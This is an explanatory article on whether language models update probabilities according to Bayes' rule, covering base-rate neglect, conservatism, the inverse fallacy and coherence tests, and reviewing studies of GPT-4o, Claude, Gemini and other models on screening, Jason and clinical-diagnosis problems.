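# Do language models perform Bayesian updates correctly when reasoning under uncertainty?

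## What counts as a correct update, and how can a model be tested for one?

Bayesian updating means revising a probability in light of new evidence. Bayes' rule combines how probable a hypothesis was beforehand with how well the evidence fits it, and gives how probable the hypothesis is now. Doctors reading test results, jurors hearing testimony and forecasters following the news all face problems of this form, and people now consult large language models on many of the same questions. Psychologists have compared human judgment with Bayes' rule since the 1960s and found errors that recur across experiments. Researchers now give language models the same problems, along with some new ones.

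### Bayes' rule in two forms

Let H stand for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence, and read the bar in P(H|E) as "given". By definition, the probability of H given E is the share of E's probability that falls on cases where H is also true:

P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

The same definition with the letters exchanged gives P(H and E) = P(E|H) × P(H). The evidence can turn up with H true or with H false, so P(E) is the sum of those two routes (the law of total probability). Substituting both into the first line gives Bayes' rule:

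P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / [P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the prior, also called the base rate when it comes from a frequency in a population. P(E|H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result, P(H|E), is the posterior.

Suppose that 1% of the people who attend a screening have a disease, and that the test comes back positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who do not. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability that someone who tests positive has the disease is (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99), or about 7.8%. Counting people gives the same answer. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 80 of them test positive. About 950 of the 9,900 healthy people also test positive, so 80 of the roughly 1,030 people who test positive have the disease.

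The odds form is often handier. Writing Bayes' rule once for H and once for "not H", and dividing one by the other, removes P(E):

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is P(E|H) / P(E|not H). In the screening example, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.096, or 8.33. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 8.33 / 99 = 0.084, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability, again 7.8%. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the patient's prior, so a positive result multiplies anyone's odds by 8.33. It raises a 1% prior to 7.8% and a 50% prior to 89%.

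### Putting a number on the error

An answer can miss 7.8% for more than one reason, and a small extension of the odds form helps to tell the reasons apart:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

The exponent a is the prior weight and b is the evidence weight. Bayes' rule sets both to 1. The idea goes back to the economist David Grether, who estimated a regression for which this formula is the implicit model (Benjamin 2018, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*). Taking logarithms makes the formula linear, so ordinary regression can estimate both weights from enough answers to problems with different priors and likelihoods. Benjamin writes the prior and evidence weights as d and c, while *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) writes them as β and α.

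Here is what different weights do to the screening problem.

| Prior weight a | Evidence weight b | Answer | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.8% | Bayes' rule |
| 0.5 | 1 | 46% | Base-rate neglect |
| 0 | 1 | 89% | Complete base-rate neglect |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.8% | Too much weight on the prior |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.8% | Conservatism (updating too little) |
| 1 | 1.5 | 20% | Overreaction to the evidence |

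Base-rate neglect is the best known of these in people. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that a set of 100 personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 people the reverse. Both groups read the same five sketches and judged how probable it was that each described an engineer. Nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a sketch about a man who enjoys carpentry and mathematical puzzles, but it is the same for both groups, so it cancels when one group's posterior odds are divided by the other's. If both groups update correctly, the result is (70/30) / (30/70), or 5.44, for every sketch. Someone who answers 50% in the group with few engineers ought to answer about 84% in the group with many. The group averages were 50% and 55%, which corresponds to a prior weight of roughly 0.12. With no sketch, people correctly answered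 30% and 70%, but with a sketch written to contain no useful information, the typical answer in both groups was 50%.

Researchers still disagree somewhat about how general this is in people. Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, confirmed the psychologists' prediction for participants who were inexperienced or had no money at stake, but found less clear evidence for the rest. Benjamin's later pooling of experiments suggests that paying for accuracy doesn't help much, since the average prior weight was 0.60 overall and 0.43 in experiments that paid.

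Conservatism is easiest to see when the two hypotheses start out equally likely, because the prior odds are then 1 and the prior weight has no effect. Benjamin gives an example from the psychologist Ward Edwards. One urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds 30% red and 70% blue. Twelve draws from an urn picked at random give eight red chips and four blue. The likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.3)^4, or almost 30, so the correct posterior for the mostly red urn is 97%. Most people intuitively say 70% or 80%, which corresponds to an evidence weight of about 0.25 or 0.4. Across the problems that Benjamin pooled from 16 papers, the average evidence weight was 0.20, or 0.38 where participants were paid. It was closer to 1 when people saw only one draw.

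People both neglect base rates and update too little. Benjamin finds no conflict between these errors, which have separate exponents and can partly cancel out. Putting Benjamin's average weights, 0.60 and 0.20, into the screening problem gives 8.8%, one percentage point from the right answer. The averages from paid experiments give 24%. This is only arithmetic, since Benjamin uses the weights to describe answers and expects them to change from problem to problem. Still, because the errors can cancel out, a tester learns little from one nearly correct answer about whether a language model weighs priors and evidence properly. Testing this requires a series of problems in which the prior and the likelihood ratio vary independently.

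Another human error is the inverse fallacy, which is giving P(E|H) when the question asks for P(H|E). It is not a matter of giving the prior or the evidence the wrong weight. In the screening problem, the inverse fallacy gives 80%, while ignoring the base rate completely gives 89%. In court it is called the prosecutor's fallacy. If a tenth of the population shares the blood type found at a crime scene, a prosecutor may argue that a suspect with that type is 90% likely to be guilty. But in a town of 1,000 people, about 100 have the type, so without other evidence the probability that any one of them is guilty is about 1%.

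The conjunction error is to rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone. This is always wrong because every case of "A and B" is also a case of A. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a past in social-justice causes, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85%. The error rate fell to 56% when another group chose which statement to bet on, and was 36% among graduate students with several statistics courses who rated each statement on a scale. People might have been committing the inverse fallacy by rating how well the description would fit a feminist bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman answered this objection with a tennis problem. In 1980, 72% of respondents thought Björn Borg more likely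 to lose the first set of a Wimbledon final and win the match than to lose the first set. The inverse fallacy does not explain this result, because the question assumed that Borg had reached the final, and it makes no sense to ask how probable that was given the result of the final.

### Three standards for a correct answer

The screening problem has an undisputed answer because it supplies every number that Bayes' rule needs. Comparing a model's reply with the posterior computed from those numbers is the simplest test and the easiest to score. But it checks only whether the model recognizes the kind of problem and gets the arithmetic right. Textbooks are full of such problems, so the model's training data may include close copies.

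Outside textbooks, the likelihoods are usually unknown. Kahneman and Tversky's method avoids this problem by holding the evidence fixed and changing only the prior. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) applies the method to patient records. The experiment leaves a patient's current data unchanged, supplies a prior risk of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and measures how far the model's next risk estimate moves for each 10 points of prior. Any difference must come from the prior. It is harder to judge from percentage points whether the difference is the right size, because the correct effect is the same at every prior only on the odds scale. With a likelihood ratio of 8.33, for example, raising the prior from 10% to 30% should raise the posterior by 30 points, while raising it from 70% to 90% should add fewer than four.

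A less demanding test is coherence, which checks whether a model's probabilities agree with one another under the rules of probability, whether or not they match the world. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that outside games of chance and random samples, probability theory does not fix the probability of an event and only constrains how probabilities relate, so two people with different knowledge can properly give different answers. Someone whose probabilities break these constraints will accept a set of bets that loses whatever happens, known as a Dutch book. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) apply this test to updating in *BASIL*. They ask the model for its prior, for the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and for its posterior. They then put the first three numbers into Bayes' rule and compare the result with the fourth. The method needs no correct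 answer, so it also works for moral judgments or for guesses about how a negotiation will end.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, ran a test of this kind on GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), both since replaced by newer models. They described a man and a woman at the same hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and asked for the probability that the man was the doctor. They then told the models that one of the two had recently performed surgery and asked again. They also asked what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. The models' posteriors were close to those calculated from their own answers using Bayes' rule, about as close as people's are.

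That result is weaker than it sounds, because the problem could hardly have exposed base-rate neglect. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite and 100% the only coherent posterior, whatever the prior. The order of the questions also affected the answers, though under Bayes' rule it shouldn't, since the facts are the same in either order. All 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100% when the percentages came first, but the median was 95% when they came last. People showed a smaller effect of the same sort.

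Finally, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a forecaster as calibrated if, whenever it announces a probability q, the event happens a fraction q of the time. For example, events to which a model gives a 70% probability should happen 70% of the time. Calibration can therefore be judged only over many forecasts.

Passing one of these tests does not imply passing the others. Take the screening clinic again and imagine three models.

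- The first gives every patient a 1% probability of disease and pays no attention to the test. Since 1% of the patients are ill, it is perfectly calibrated. It is still wrong about everyone who tests positive, where the computed posterior is 7.8%. If it also gives the correct 80% and 9.6% when someone asks about the test, it is incoherent as well.
- The second has the test figures right but puts the prior at 10%, and tells patients with a positive result that their risk is 48%. That is exactly what Bayes' rule makes of its own numbers, so it is coherent. It does not match the posterior computed from the clinic's true figures, and it is badly calibrated, because only 7.8% of those patients are ill.
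- The third solves the problem as written and answers 7.8%. A hospital then uses it, with the same figures, on a population in which 5% of people have the disease. About 30% of those who test positive there are ill. The model's answer is correct for the problem it was given and coherent, and it is far from calibrated for the people in front of it.

For forecasts of real events, researchers often report a Brier score, the mean squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. If a model gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not, the gaps are 0.2 and 0.3, and the Brier score is the average of their squares, 0.065. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% both times would have scored 0.25. Better calibration improves the score, and so does telling cases apart. At the original clinic, the model that gives everyone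 1% scores 0.0099, and one that gives each patient the correct posterior scores 0.0094. Both are calibrated, but the second scores better because it uses the test result. The difference is small because the disease is rare, which is a reason to compare Brier scores only on the same set of questions.

### Getting a probability out of a model

All of these tests need a number from the model, and there are several ways to obtain one.

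The most direct way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) prompts the model for its best guess and the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the guess is correct given the evidence. The model generates this probability the same way it generates any other text. *ConfTuner* (2025) explains that, after the word "Confidence:", the model assigns a score to each candidate number from 0 to 100, and the softmax formula turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one. For example, a model might have a 40% chance of printing "80", a 35% chance of printing "95" and a 25% chance of printing "50". Its most probable reply is 80% and its average reply is about 78%, but a single run could print any of the three.

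A second method reads the probabilities a model assigns to the next word instead of asking it to state a number. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) cut a text off just before the outcome ("The die lands on face number") and recorded how the model divided its probability among the possible endings. This requires access to the model's internal scores, so they used only models whose weights are public. The revised version of the paper covers ten models, the newest of which are two Qwen3 models from July 2025. In their leading example, they gave Llama-3.3-70B figures on burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff. When a multiple-choice question asked for the probability that a staff member named Sam had anxiety, the model assigned a probability of 99.96% to the correct answer, which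 was 11%. When it completed a sentence naming the condition Sam was most likely to have, it assigned 99.08% to anxiety, although the same figures make burnout more probable, at about 15%.

The contrast is striking, but the two prompts set slightly different tasks. One requires the probability of a single condition, while the other requires a comparison of all three, with no room for working before the answer. The 99.08% also should not be read as the model's probability that Sam has anxiety. A perfect reasoner completing a sentence about what is "most likely" would also put nearly all its probability on one word, so the model's mistake was only in which word it chose. The die is a cleaner case because the next-word probabilities should match the probabilities of the outcomes. Llama-3.3-70B came close to equal probabilities for a single fair roll, but mentioning an earlier, unrelated roll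 distorted them. The method also has practical problems. In the hospital problems, Mistral-Small-24B put an average of about a quarter of its probability on continuations that the scoring left out, partly because some of them put the diagnosis in bold.

A tester can also ask a model the same question many times and count the answers. The count depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's choice among words. If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% at temperature 1, it answers "yes" about 69% of the time at temperature 0.5 and every time at temperature 0. A more serious problem is that the model may give the best single answer every time. If asked a hundred times whether a patient with a 7.8% risk is ill, a model may sensibly answer "no" a hundred times. The count would imply a probability of zero, though the model could still state 7.8% when asked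 for a number. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general problem. Repeated sampling assumes that variation in the output reflects uncertainty about the answer. When sampled probabilities break the rules of probability, either the model's underlying probabilities are incoherent or that assumption has failed, and the data alone may not show which.

Whether any of these numbers counts as a belief depends on what "belief" means. Mondal and colleagues suggest that the probability of the next word could be interpreted as a credence. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* rejects this because such a number estimates how often a word follows a text, and a model may be perfectly calibrated about words while giving high probability to a false statement because it is a plausible continuation. Atwell and colleagues use "belief" only for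 the estimate that a model gives when asked, and assume nothing about an inner state behind it. That seems enough for studying updates, since a user who relies on the model receives the stated number.

Asking a model for a probability does not show whether the model acts on it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared the probabilities that models stated with the choices they made when a prompt set the minimum probability for acting. The choices varied systematically, as they would if the models had degrees of belief, but weaker models' choices did not always fit both the stated probability and the instructed threshold. The study concludes that a stated probability is a useful directional measure of belief, and that more capable models come considerably closer to acting on the probabilities they state.

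## Do language models neglect base rates?

Language models use base rates almost perfectly when a problem states every number, but the leading models of 2024 nearly ignored them when the evidence was a description of a person. Li and Rui (2024) found both patterns in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, using three experiments that provided progressively less information in the prompt. The first supplied the prior and the likelihoods, the second only the prior, and the third neither.

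### Problems that state every number

Li and Rui tested models on fully stated problems in August 2024, using 16 puzzles adapted from studies of human judgment. In one puzzle, someone attacks a person in a city where 15% of the population is at least 185 cm tall. A witness who judges height correctly 80% of the time says the attacker was at least that tall. The prior odds are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the posterior probability that the witness is right is 41%. Ignoring the base rate gives 80%. Five leading models of the time (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large) answered between 40% and 43% in an average of 96% of runs. Six smaller or older models, including GPT-3.5, did so in 11%, and fewer than 35% of people in the earlier studies got it right.

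The leading models did worse, at 75%, on a version in which tall and short people are equally common in the city but only 15% of such attackers are tall. The answer is still 41%. Psychologists have found that people do better when the base rate seems to bear on the cause of the event, as this one does. The models may have done worse because the prompt also contains an irrelevant base rate of 50%. Their lowest score, 39%, came on a version with two witnesses who contradict each other, but its answer key is wrong. Li and Rui again counted answers near 41% as correct. If the second witness is right 70% of the time, says that the attacker was short and errs independently of the first, the posterior odds are (15/85) × 4 × (0.3/0.7), which makes the probability 23%.

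A medical experiment on GPT-4 also found little sign of base-rate neglect. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, tested models on clinical cases involving ten biases. According to Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, each case had two versions with the same clinical facts, and GPT-4 answered both in the roles of 500 imaginary clinicians. It showed bias in nine of the ten cases. For example, it recommended a lung operation in 75% of its replies when the case gave survival statistics and in 12% when it gave mortality statistics.

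Base-rate neglect was the exception. Wang and Redelmeier report that GPT-4 corrected for false positives in 94% of replies to one version of a question about a positive viral screening test and 93% of replies to the other, a difference that chance easily explains (P = 0.431). Petrova presents these figures as the accuracy of the model's calculations at high and low prevalence. The original measure seems looser, since a reply can allow for false positives without reaching the right posterior, so the two percentages don't establish that GPT-4 weighted the prior correctly. Many textbooks also use the screening test to teach Bayes' rule, so it was the easiest of the ten cases to recognize.

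By November 2026, problems of this kind had become too easy to reveal differences between models. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, wrote 24 scenarios, each with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, and used 20 of them for the main test. For a test that detects 90% of true cases and gives false alarms in 10% of the others, the correct posteriors are 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%, while someone who ignores the base rate would always answer 90%. The prior weight, estimated by regression, was 1.00, the correct value, for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3-8B, a small model run without a reasoning mode. Average errors were at most 0.02 percentage points, so the models had almost no room to benefit from rewriting the probabilities as counts out of 10,000, which helps people.

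How the question was asked still slightly affected one of the new models. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Claude Sonnet 5.5's prior weight fell to 0.94 and its average error rose to one percentage point. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash remained almost exactly right.

Jhang then put the same kind of numbers into short stories and asked a different group of models for a single estimate. The average error of gpt-oss-120b, the only one with reasoning switched on, was 0.07 points. Gemma 4 26B, GPT-4o-mini, Nemotron 3.5 120B and Qwen3-8B had average errors of 11 to 26 points. There were only eight stories, and some of the error may come from the answer scales, which ran from 0 to 7, 13, 15, 23 or 100. It is also unclear how much of the error came from misusing the prior. On the percentage scale, Qwen3-8B repeated one of the story's three percentages in 14 of 32 answers,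 which suggests it was copying numbers more than weighting them badly.

### Cases that give a description

In real cases, people rarely know the likelihoods. Li and Rui's second experiment, from July 2024, therefore follows Kahneman and Tversky's engineers and lawyers problem. In the prompt, psychologists have written descriptions of 100 successful professors, and the model reads one chosen at random, about a man named Jason. In one version, 75 of the professors are computer scientists and 25 work in the humanities. In the other, the numbers are reversed. The model must estimate the probability that Jason is a computer scientist.

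The prior odds are 3 in one version and 1/3 in the other. The likelihood ratio cancels, as in the original problem, so a correct reasoner's posterior odds differ between the versions by a factor of 9. In the weighted form of Bayes' rule, the factor is 9^a, where a is the prior weight, so a equals the logarithm of the observed factor divided by the logarithm of 9.

Li and Rui used three descriptions of a man named Jason and put each question to each model 300 times. One describes him only as 30, married, able, motivated and well liked. In another, he enjoys coding and mathematical puzzles but not drawing or writing. In the third, he is imaginative, emotional, fond of reading and not very technical. The table gives the prior weights that follow from their results.

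| | Uninformative description | Typical computer scientist | Typical humanities professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| People | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The figures for people come from Kahneman and Tversky's experiment and later replications, which used 70 and 30 instead of 75 and 25, so the correct factor for them is 5.44. Results varied considerably, and the original experiment gave a prior weight of only about 0.12. On average, people gave the base rate a little under half its proper weight whatever the description, whereas most of the models gave it full weight when the description was empty and almost none when it fitted a stereotype. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro, on the computer-science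 description, reached the human average.

The good results in the first column are weaker evidence of Bayesian updating than they seem, because a model can produce them by repeating the percentage in the prompt without combining it with other information.

For the computer-science description, GPT-4o gave a probability of 74% that the person was a computer scientist when a quarter of the professors were, and 78% when three quarters were. An answer of 74% from a prior of 25% implies a likelihood ratio of about 8.5, and the same evidence should have raised a prior of 75% to 96%. Raising it only to 78% implies that a love of coding is hardly evidence at all. Base-rate neglect thus made the model too cautious when the base rate and the description agreed. The strength of the description doesn't explain the similar answers, because a description strong enough to make the base rate nearly irrelevant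 would have put both close to 100%.

Li and Rui removed the error by changing one word, "indicate", to "compute". GPT-4o's answers for the computer-science description became 95% and 67%, and those for the humanities description went from 24% in both versions to 41% and 8%. The corresponding prior weights are 1.05 and 0.97. The 95% and 67% answers are also consistent with each other, since both imply a likelihood ratio of about 6. Asking for the "posterior probability" or the "posterior" worked about as well, with prior weights between 0.99 and 1.12. Li and Rui tried these changes only on GPT-4o, and explain that the new words made it work through Bayes' rule step by step. GPT-4o could evidently combine a base rate with a description, but it didn't do so when asked an ordinary question about Jason, and few users asking about a patient or a job applicant will think to ask for a posterior.

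More general instructions have helped less. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, told models from 2023 and 2024 to think as a rational investor, and found only a modest improvement across a set of preference and belief questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on a collection that mixes base-rate problems with anchoring, sunk costs and attachment to the status quo. The triggers for these biases shifted answers by 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale, and prompts against bias lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. These figures are pooled, so they don't isolate the results for base-rate problems. In later experiments, which tried to correct the bias by altering the models' internal activity, one "debiasing" text stated that earlier examples of similar situations "do not reliably predict future performance",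 which is bad advice for a base-rate problem.

Bini and colleagues also included a version of the engineers and lawyers problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly gave the rational answer, as it did on all ten of their questions about beliefs. That seems to conflict with its prior weights of 0.43 and 0.11 in the Jason test. The most likely explanation is that Bini and colleagues put both base rates in the same prompt, which makes it clear that the base rate is what changed and that the answers should differ. Li and Rui gave their models one version at a time, as a user would.

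All these models are now old, and there appear to be no tests of described cases on models from 2026. Jhang's problems for the newest models don't fill this gap because they state every likelihood. The effect of "compute" is a reason to expect better results from models that reason step by step by default, but how much weight such a model gives the prior on a problem like Jason's still has to be measured.

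### When the model must supply the base rate

Li and Rui's third experiment, in August 2024, gave five models a description of a person but no numbers. It described Adam, a graduate student in the United States in 2021, as quiet, intelligent, curious about plants, good at puzzles and devoted to animals. The models estimated how likely he was to be studying agricultural and veterinary science, business administration or computer science. In separate prompts, they estimated each field's share of graduate students and rated how similar Adam was to a typical student in it.

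The models estimated that 2% to 5% of graduate students were in agricultural and veterinary science, well below the other two fields, but gave Adam a 44% to 76% probability of studying it. Across the fields, the probabilities correlated strongly with the similarity ratings (0.87 to 0.98) and negatively with the base rates (−0.84 to −0.95). The negative correlations arise partly because Li and Rui wrote the sketch to resemble a student in the smallest field.

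Li and Rui conclude that the models judged by resemblance. They also argue that the posteriors should have stayed near the priors because the sketch was uninformative. Their evidence is that the models' own likelihoods were nearly the same whether or not Adam studied a given field. This argument is weak, because a deep love for animals is surely more common among future vets than among business students. The prompt for the likelihoods was also strange. It asked how probable it was that "the personality sketch was about Adam" if he was enrolled in a certain field. GPT-4o answered 75% for agricultural and veterinary science and 74% for a different field, but only 14% for business and 39% for computer science. The 74% for all other fields together is hard to reconcile with such low figures for two of the large ones, so the model probably misunderstood the question.

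Their conclusion holds without that step. GPT-4o's separate figures for the fields, taken at face value, make the sketch 75/14, or 5.4, times as probable for a student of agricultural and veterinary science as for a business student. GPT-4o also estimated that business had five times as many students (20% against 4%), so the two fields should come out about equally likely. Instead, it gave agricultural and veterinary science 62% and business 9%, a ratio of 6.9, which is even higher than the 5.4 that ignoring the base rates completely would have produced.

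Rewording helped less here than in the Jason test. Li and Rui tried four prompts with increasingly strong instructions to use Bayes' rule, but GPT-4o mostly mentioned the rule and kept judging by resemblance. It calculated only with the last prompt, which told it to estimate the prior and both likelihoods before combining them. The probability it gave for agricultural and veterinary science fell from 44–70% to 26–42%.

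Even then, the calculation started from the wrong prior. When Li and Rui asked GPT-4o directly for the field's share of students, its estimate was 2% to 4%, but it used 10% to 30% when judging Adam. With a likelihood ratio of 10, a prior of 3% leads to a posterior of 24%, and a prior of 20% leads to 71%. A model that starts from too high a prior can follow Bayes' rule exactly, with both weights at 1, and still appear to neglect the base rate. The sketch may have already raised the model's estimate of how common such students are, in which case the same evidence was counted twice. Li and Rui did not test this explanation, but they recommend putting base rates into the prompt. Asking for the base rate in a separate conversation, before describing the case, should avoid the double counting.

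Poker players also have to supply the base rate themselves, but anyone can check it by counting the possible hands. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 estimates from Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, of what an opponent was holding in a two-player game. They compared these estimates with the probabilities that follow from the cards alone and with a posterior that also uses the opponent's actions. Llama-3.1-70B gave weak ("trash") hands a probability of 17%, but the correct figure was 66%.

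Ilanyan and Jain call this severe base-rate neglect, but their comparison doesn't separate neglect from ignorance of the base rate, since the model had to work out for itself how common weak hands are. The model also handled the evidence poorly. Its revisions were three to six times too large and had almost no correlation (about 0.06) with what the opponent's actions implied. Ilanyan and Jain also describe the model's beliefs as inert, because the beliefs were closer to the probabilities from the cards alone than to the full posterior. But the two distances differed by only 0.014 on a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to at most 1, so the beliefs were about equally far from both.

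### Is preference training the cause?

Li and Rui suspect that the neglect comes from preference training, the stage at which a model learns from human choices between pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to give the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one by minimizing

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen answer, y_r the rejected answer and r the score. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1, so the loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Each comparison contains exactly one chosen and one rejected answer. Li and Rui argue that the training therefore does not reflect how common each kind of answer is and rewards attention to whatever distinguishes them, which would amount to judging by representative features. They attribute the models'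 success on fully stated problems to the many worked probability exercises in their training data.

The argument conflates the base rate of a kind of answer in the training data with the base rate given in a prompt, such as the number of computer scientists. If the people comparing answers prefer correct ones, the same loss function will reward a model for using the number in the prompt. The effect of "compute" is also evidence against a simple version of the conjecture, because the same GPT-4o model gave the base rate its full weight once the wording changed. At most, then, preference training affects when a model applies the rule. Models may also have learned base-rate neglect from their training text, since people wrote most of it.

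Other findings on training are mixed. Huang and colleagues cite work by Itzhak and colleagues (2024) in which instruction tuning, the broader stage that teaches a model to follow requests, amplified certain biases. Bini and colleagues found that larger and more recent models answered questions about beliefs more rationally, even though they think such models rely more heavily on preference training. The same models gave more human-like and less rational answers to questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, which Bini and colleagues attribute to that training. But newer models also differ from older ones in size and data, so comparing generations can't isolate the effect of one stage of training. Li and Rui tested only models that had already been through instruction tuning. Running the Jason test on one model before and after preference training would test the conjecture directly.

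### Too much weight on prevalence

Some models give base rates too much weight in medical diagnosis. *Deductive Constraint Satisfaction vs. Prevalence Priors* introduces DiagRare, a set of 696 clinical cases covering 58 diseases, designed so that the correct disease can be deduced from which findings are present or absent. Accuracy ranged from 31.6% to 100% across the five models tested. The weakest model made 476 errors, and in 278 of them it gave the same common diagnosis for cases spanning 45 unrelated diseases.

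Claude Sonnet 4.6, since succeeded by Sonnet 5.5, made a subtler error. In rare-disease cases, it included the correct diagnosis in its top three 99.7% of the time but ranked it first only 86.3% of the time. The paper interprets this to mean that the model deduced the candidates correctly but prevalence then distorted its ranking.

Whether that is a mistake depends on how conclusive the cases are. If the findings exclude every other disease, the likelihood ratio is infinite and prevalence should have no effect. If a common disease remains possible, ranking it above a rare one can be correct under Bayes' rule. Claude's results are compatible with some remaining ambiguity. Its accuracy rose from 84.5% to 97.0% as the cases ruled out more findings, and fell as they added positive ones. This could be because an absent finding can eliminate a rival disease, while many diseases share the same positive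 findings. Rankings also don't show whether a model gives the prior too much weight or the evidence too little, since either would favor the common disease. A version of DiagRare in which models gave probabilities and the stated prevalence varied could distinguish these two errors.

### Base rates about men and women

A model may also use a base rate itself but object when someone else does. The surgery problem from Vitali and Banaji, in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether a man or a woman was the doctor, is part of a larger replication of experiments that Cao and colleagues (2019) ran on people. Before being told about the surgery, GPT-4o typically put the probability that the man was the doctor at about 73%, and Claude put it at 67%, so both used a difference between the sexes as a prior.

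In a second experiment, each model solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant and did some unrelated tasks. It then read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and about "Person X", who said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. People's median ratings were 3 or 4. GPT-4o's were 2 on every scale and Claude's were 1. In a preliminary experiment with imaginary money, Claude typically gave nothing to Person X and 15 cents to someone who said the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors, while GPT-4o treated the two speakers almost alike. Vitali and Banaji call this pattern Bayesian hypocrisy.

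In the surgery case, the charge of base-rate neglect is partly unfair. The models almost always assumed that no nurses perform surgery. If so, anyone who has performed surgery is a doctor, so the man and the woman are equally likely to be doctors and Person X is wrong. The base rate matters only if some nurses perform surgery. Low ratings of Person X's accuracy are therefore consistent with the models' own figures, but those figures don't explain why the models also rated Person X as unfair and unintelligent.

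Another preliminary experiment avoids most of this difficulty. It replaced the surgeons with a man and a woman who had both carved a pig, put out a fire or poured concrete, and Person X judged the man more likely to be a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker. Plenty of people who are not butchers have carved a pig, so the share of men in the trade remains relevant. People condemned Person X less in these cases than in the doctor case, and not significantly in the construction worker case. Both models condemned the statement in all three cases.

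## Do they mistake the probability of the evidence for the probability of the hypothesis?

The inverse fallacy is giving P(E|H) when the question asks for P(H|E). In the screening problem, it produces an answer of 80%. The leading models of 2026 avoid it when a problem states every number, and GPT-4 avoided it on one such question in 2023. It is largely unknown whether models commit it when a problem doesn't state every number, because few experiments could distinguish it from other errors.

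People often commit this fallacy. Franco (2007), in *The inverse fallacy and quantum formalism*, cites two experiments from the 1970s in which participants' typical estimate of P(disease|symptom) almost equaled the value of P(symptom|disease) they had just read. In a 1982 study by David Eddy, about 95% of physicians estimated that the probability of breast cancer given a positive mammogram was close to the probability of a positive mammogram given breast cancer.

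Some psychologists think people give P(E|H) because they undervalue base rates, while others think people ignore base rates because they confuse P(E|H) with P(H|E). Franco supports the second view by citing an experiment by Wolfe (1995), in which participants trained to tell the two probabilities apart neglected base rates less often than a control group. This confusion probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's base-rate neglect in the Jason test, because the word "compute" corrected the neglect without indicating which probability was wanted.

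### The prosecutor's fallacy

*Probabilities for propositions*, a text on forensic evidence, notes that prosecutors are not the only people at risk of the prosecutor's fallacy. In court, the misread number is often the probability of the evidence if the suspect is innocent. The prosecutor in the blood-type example mistook a 10% match rate for a 10% chance of innocence. The same mistake in the screening problem turns the 9.6% false-positive rate into a 9.6% chance that the patient is healthy, and so a 90.4% chance of disease.

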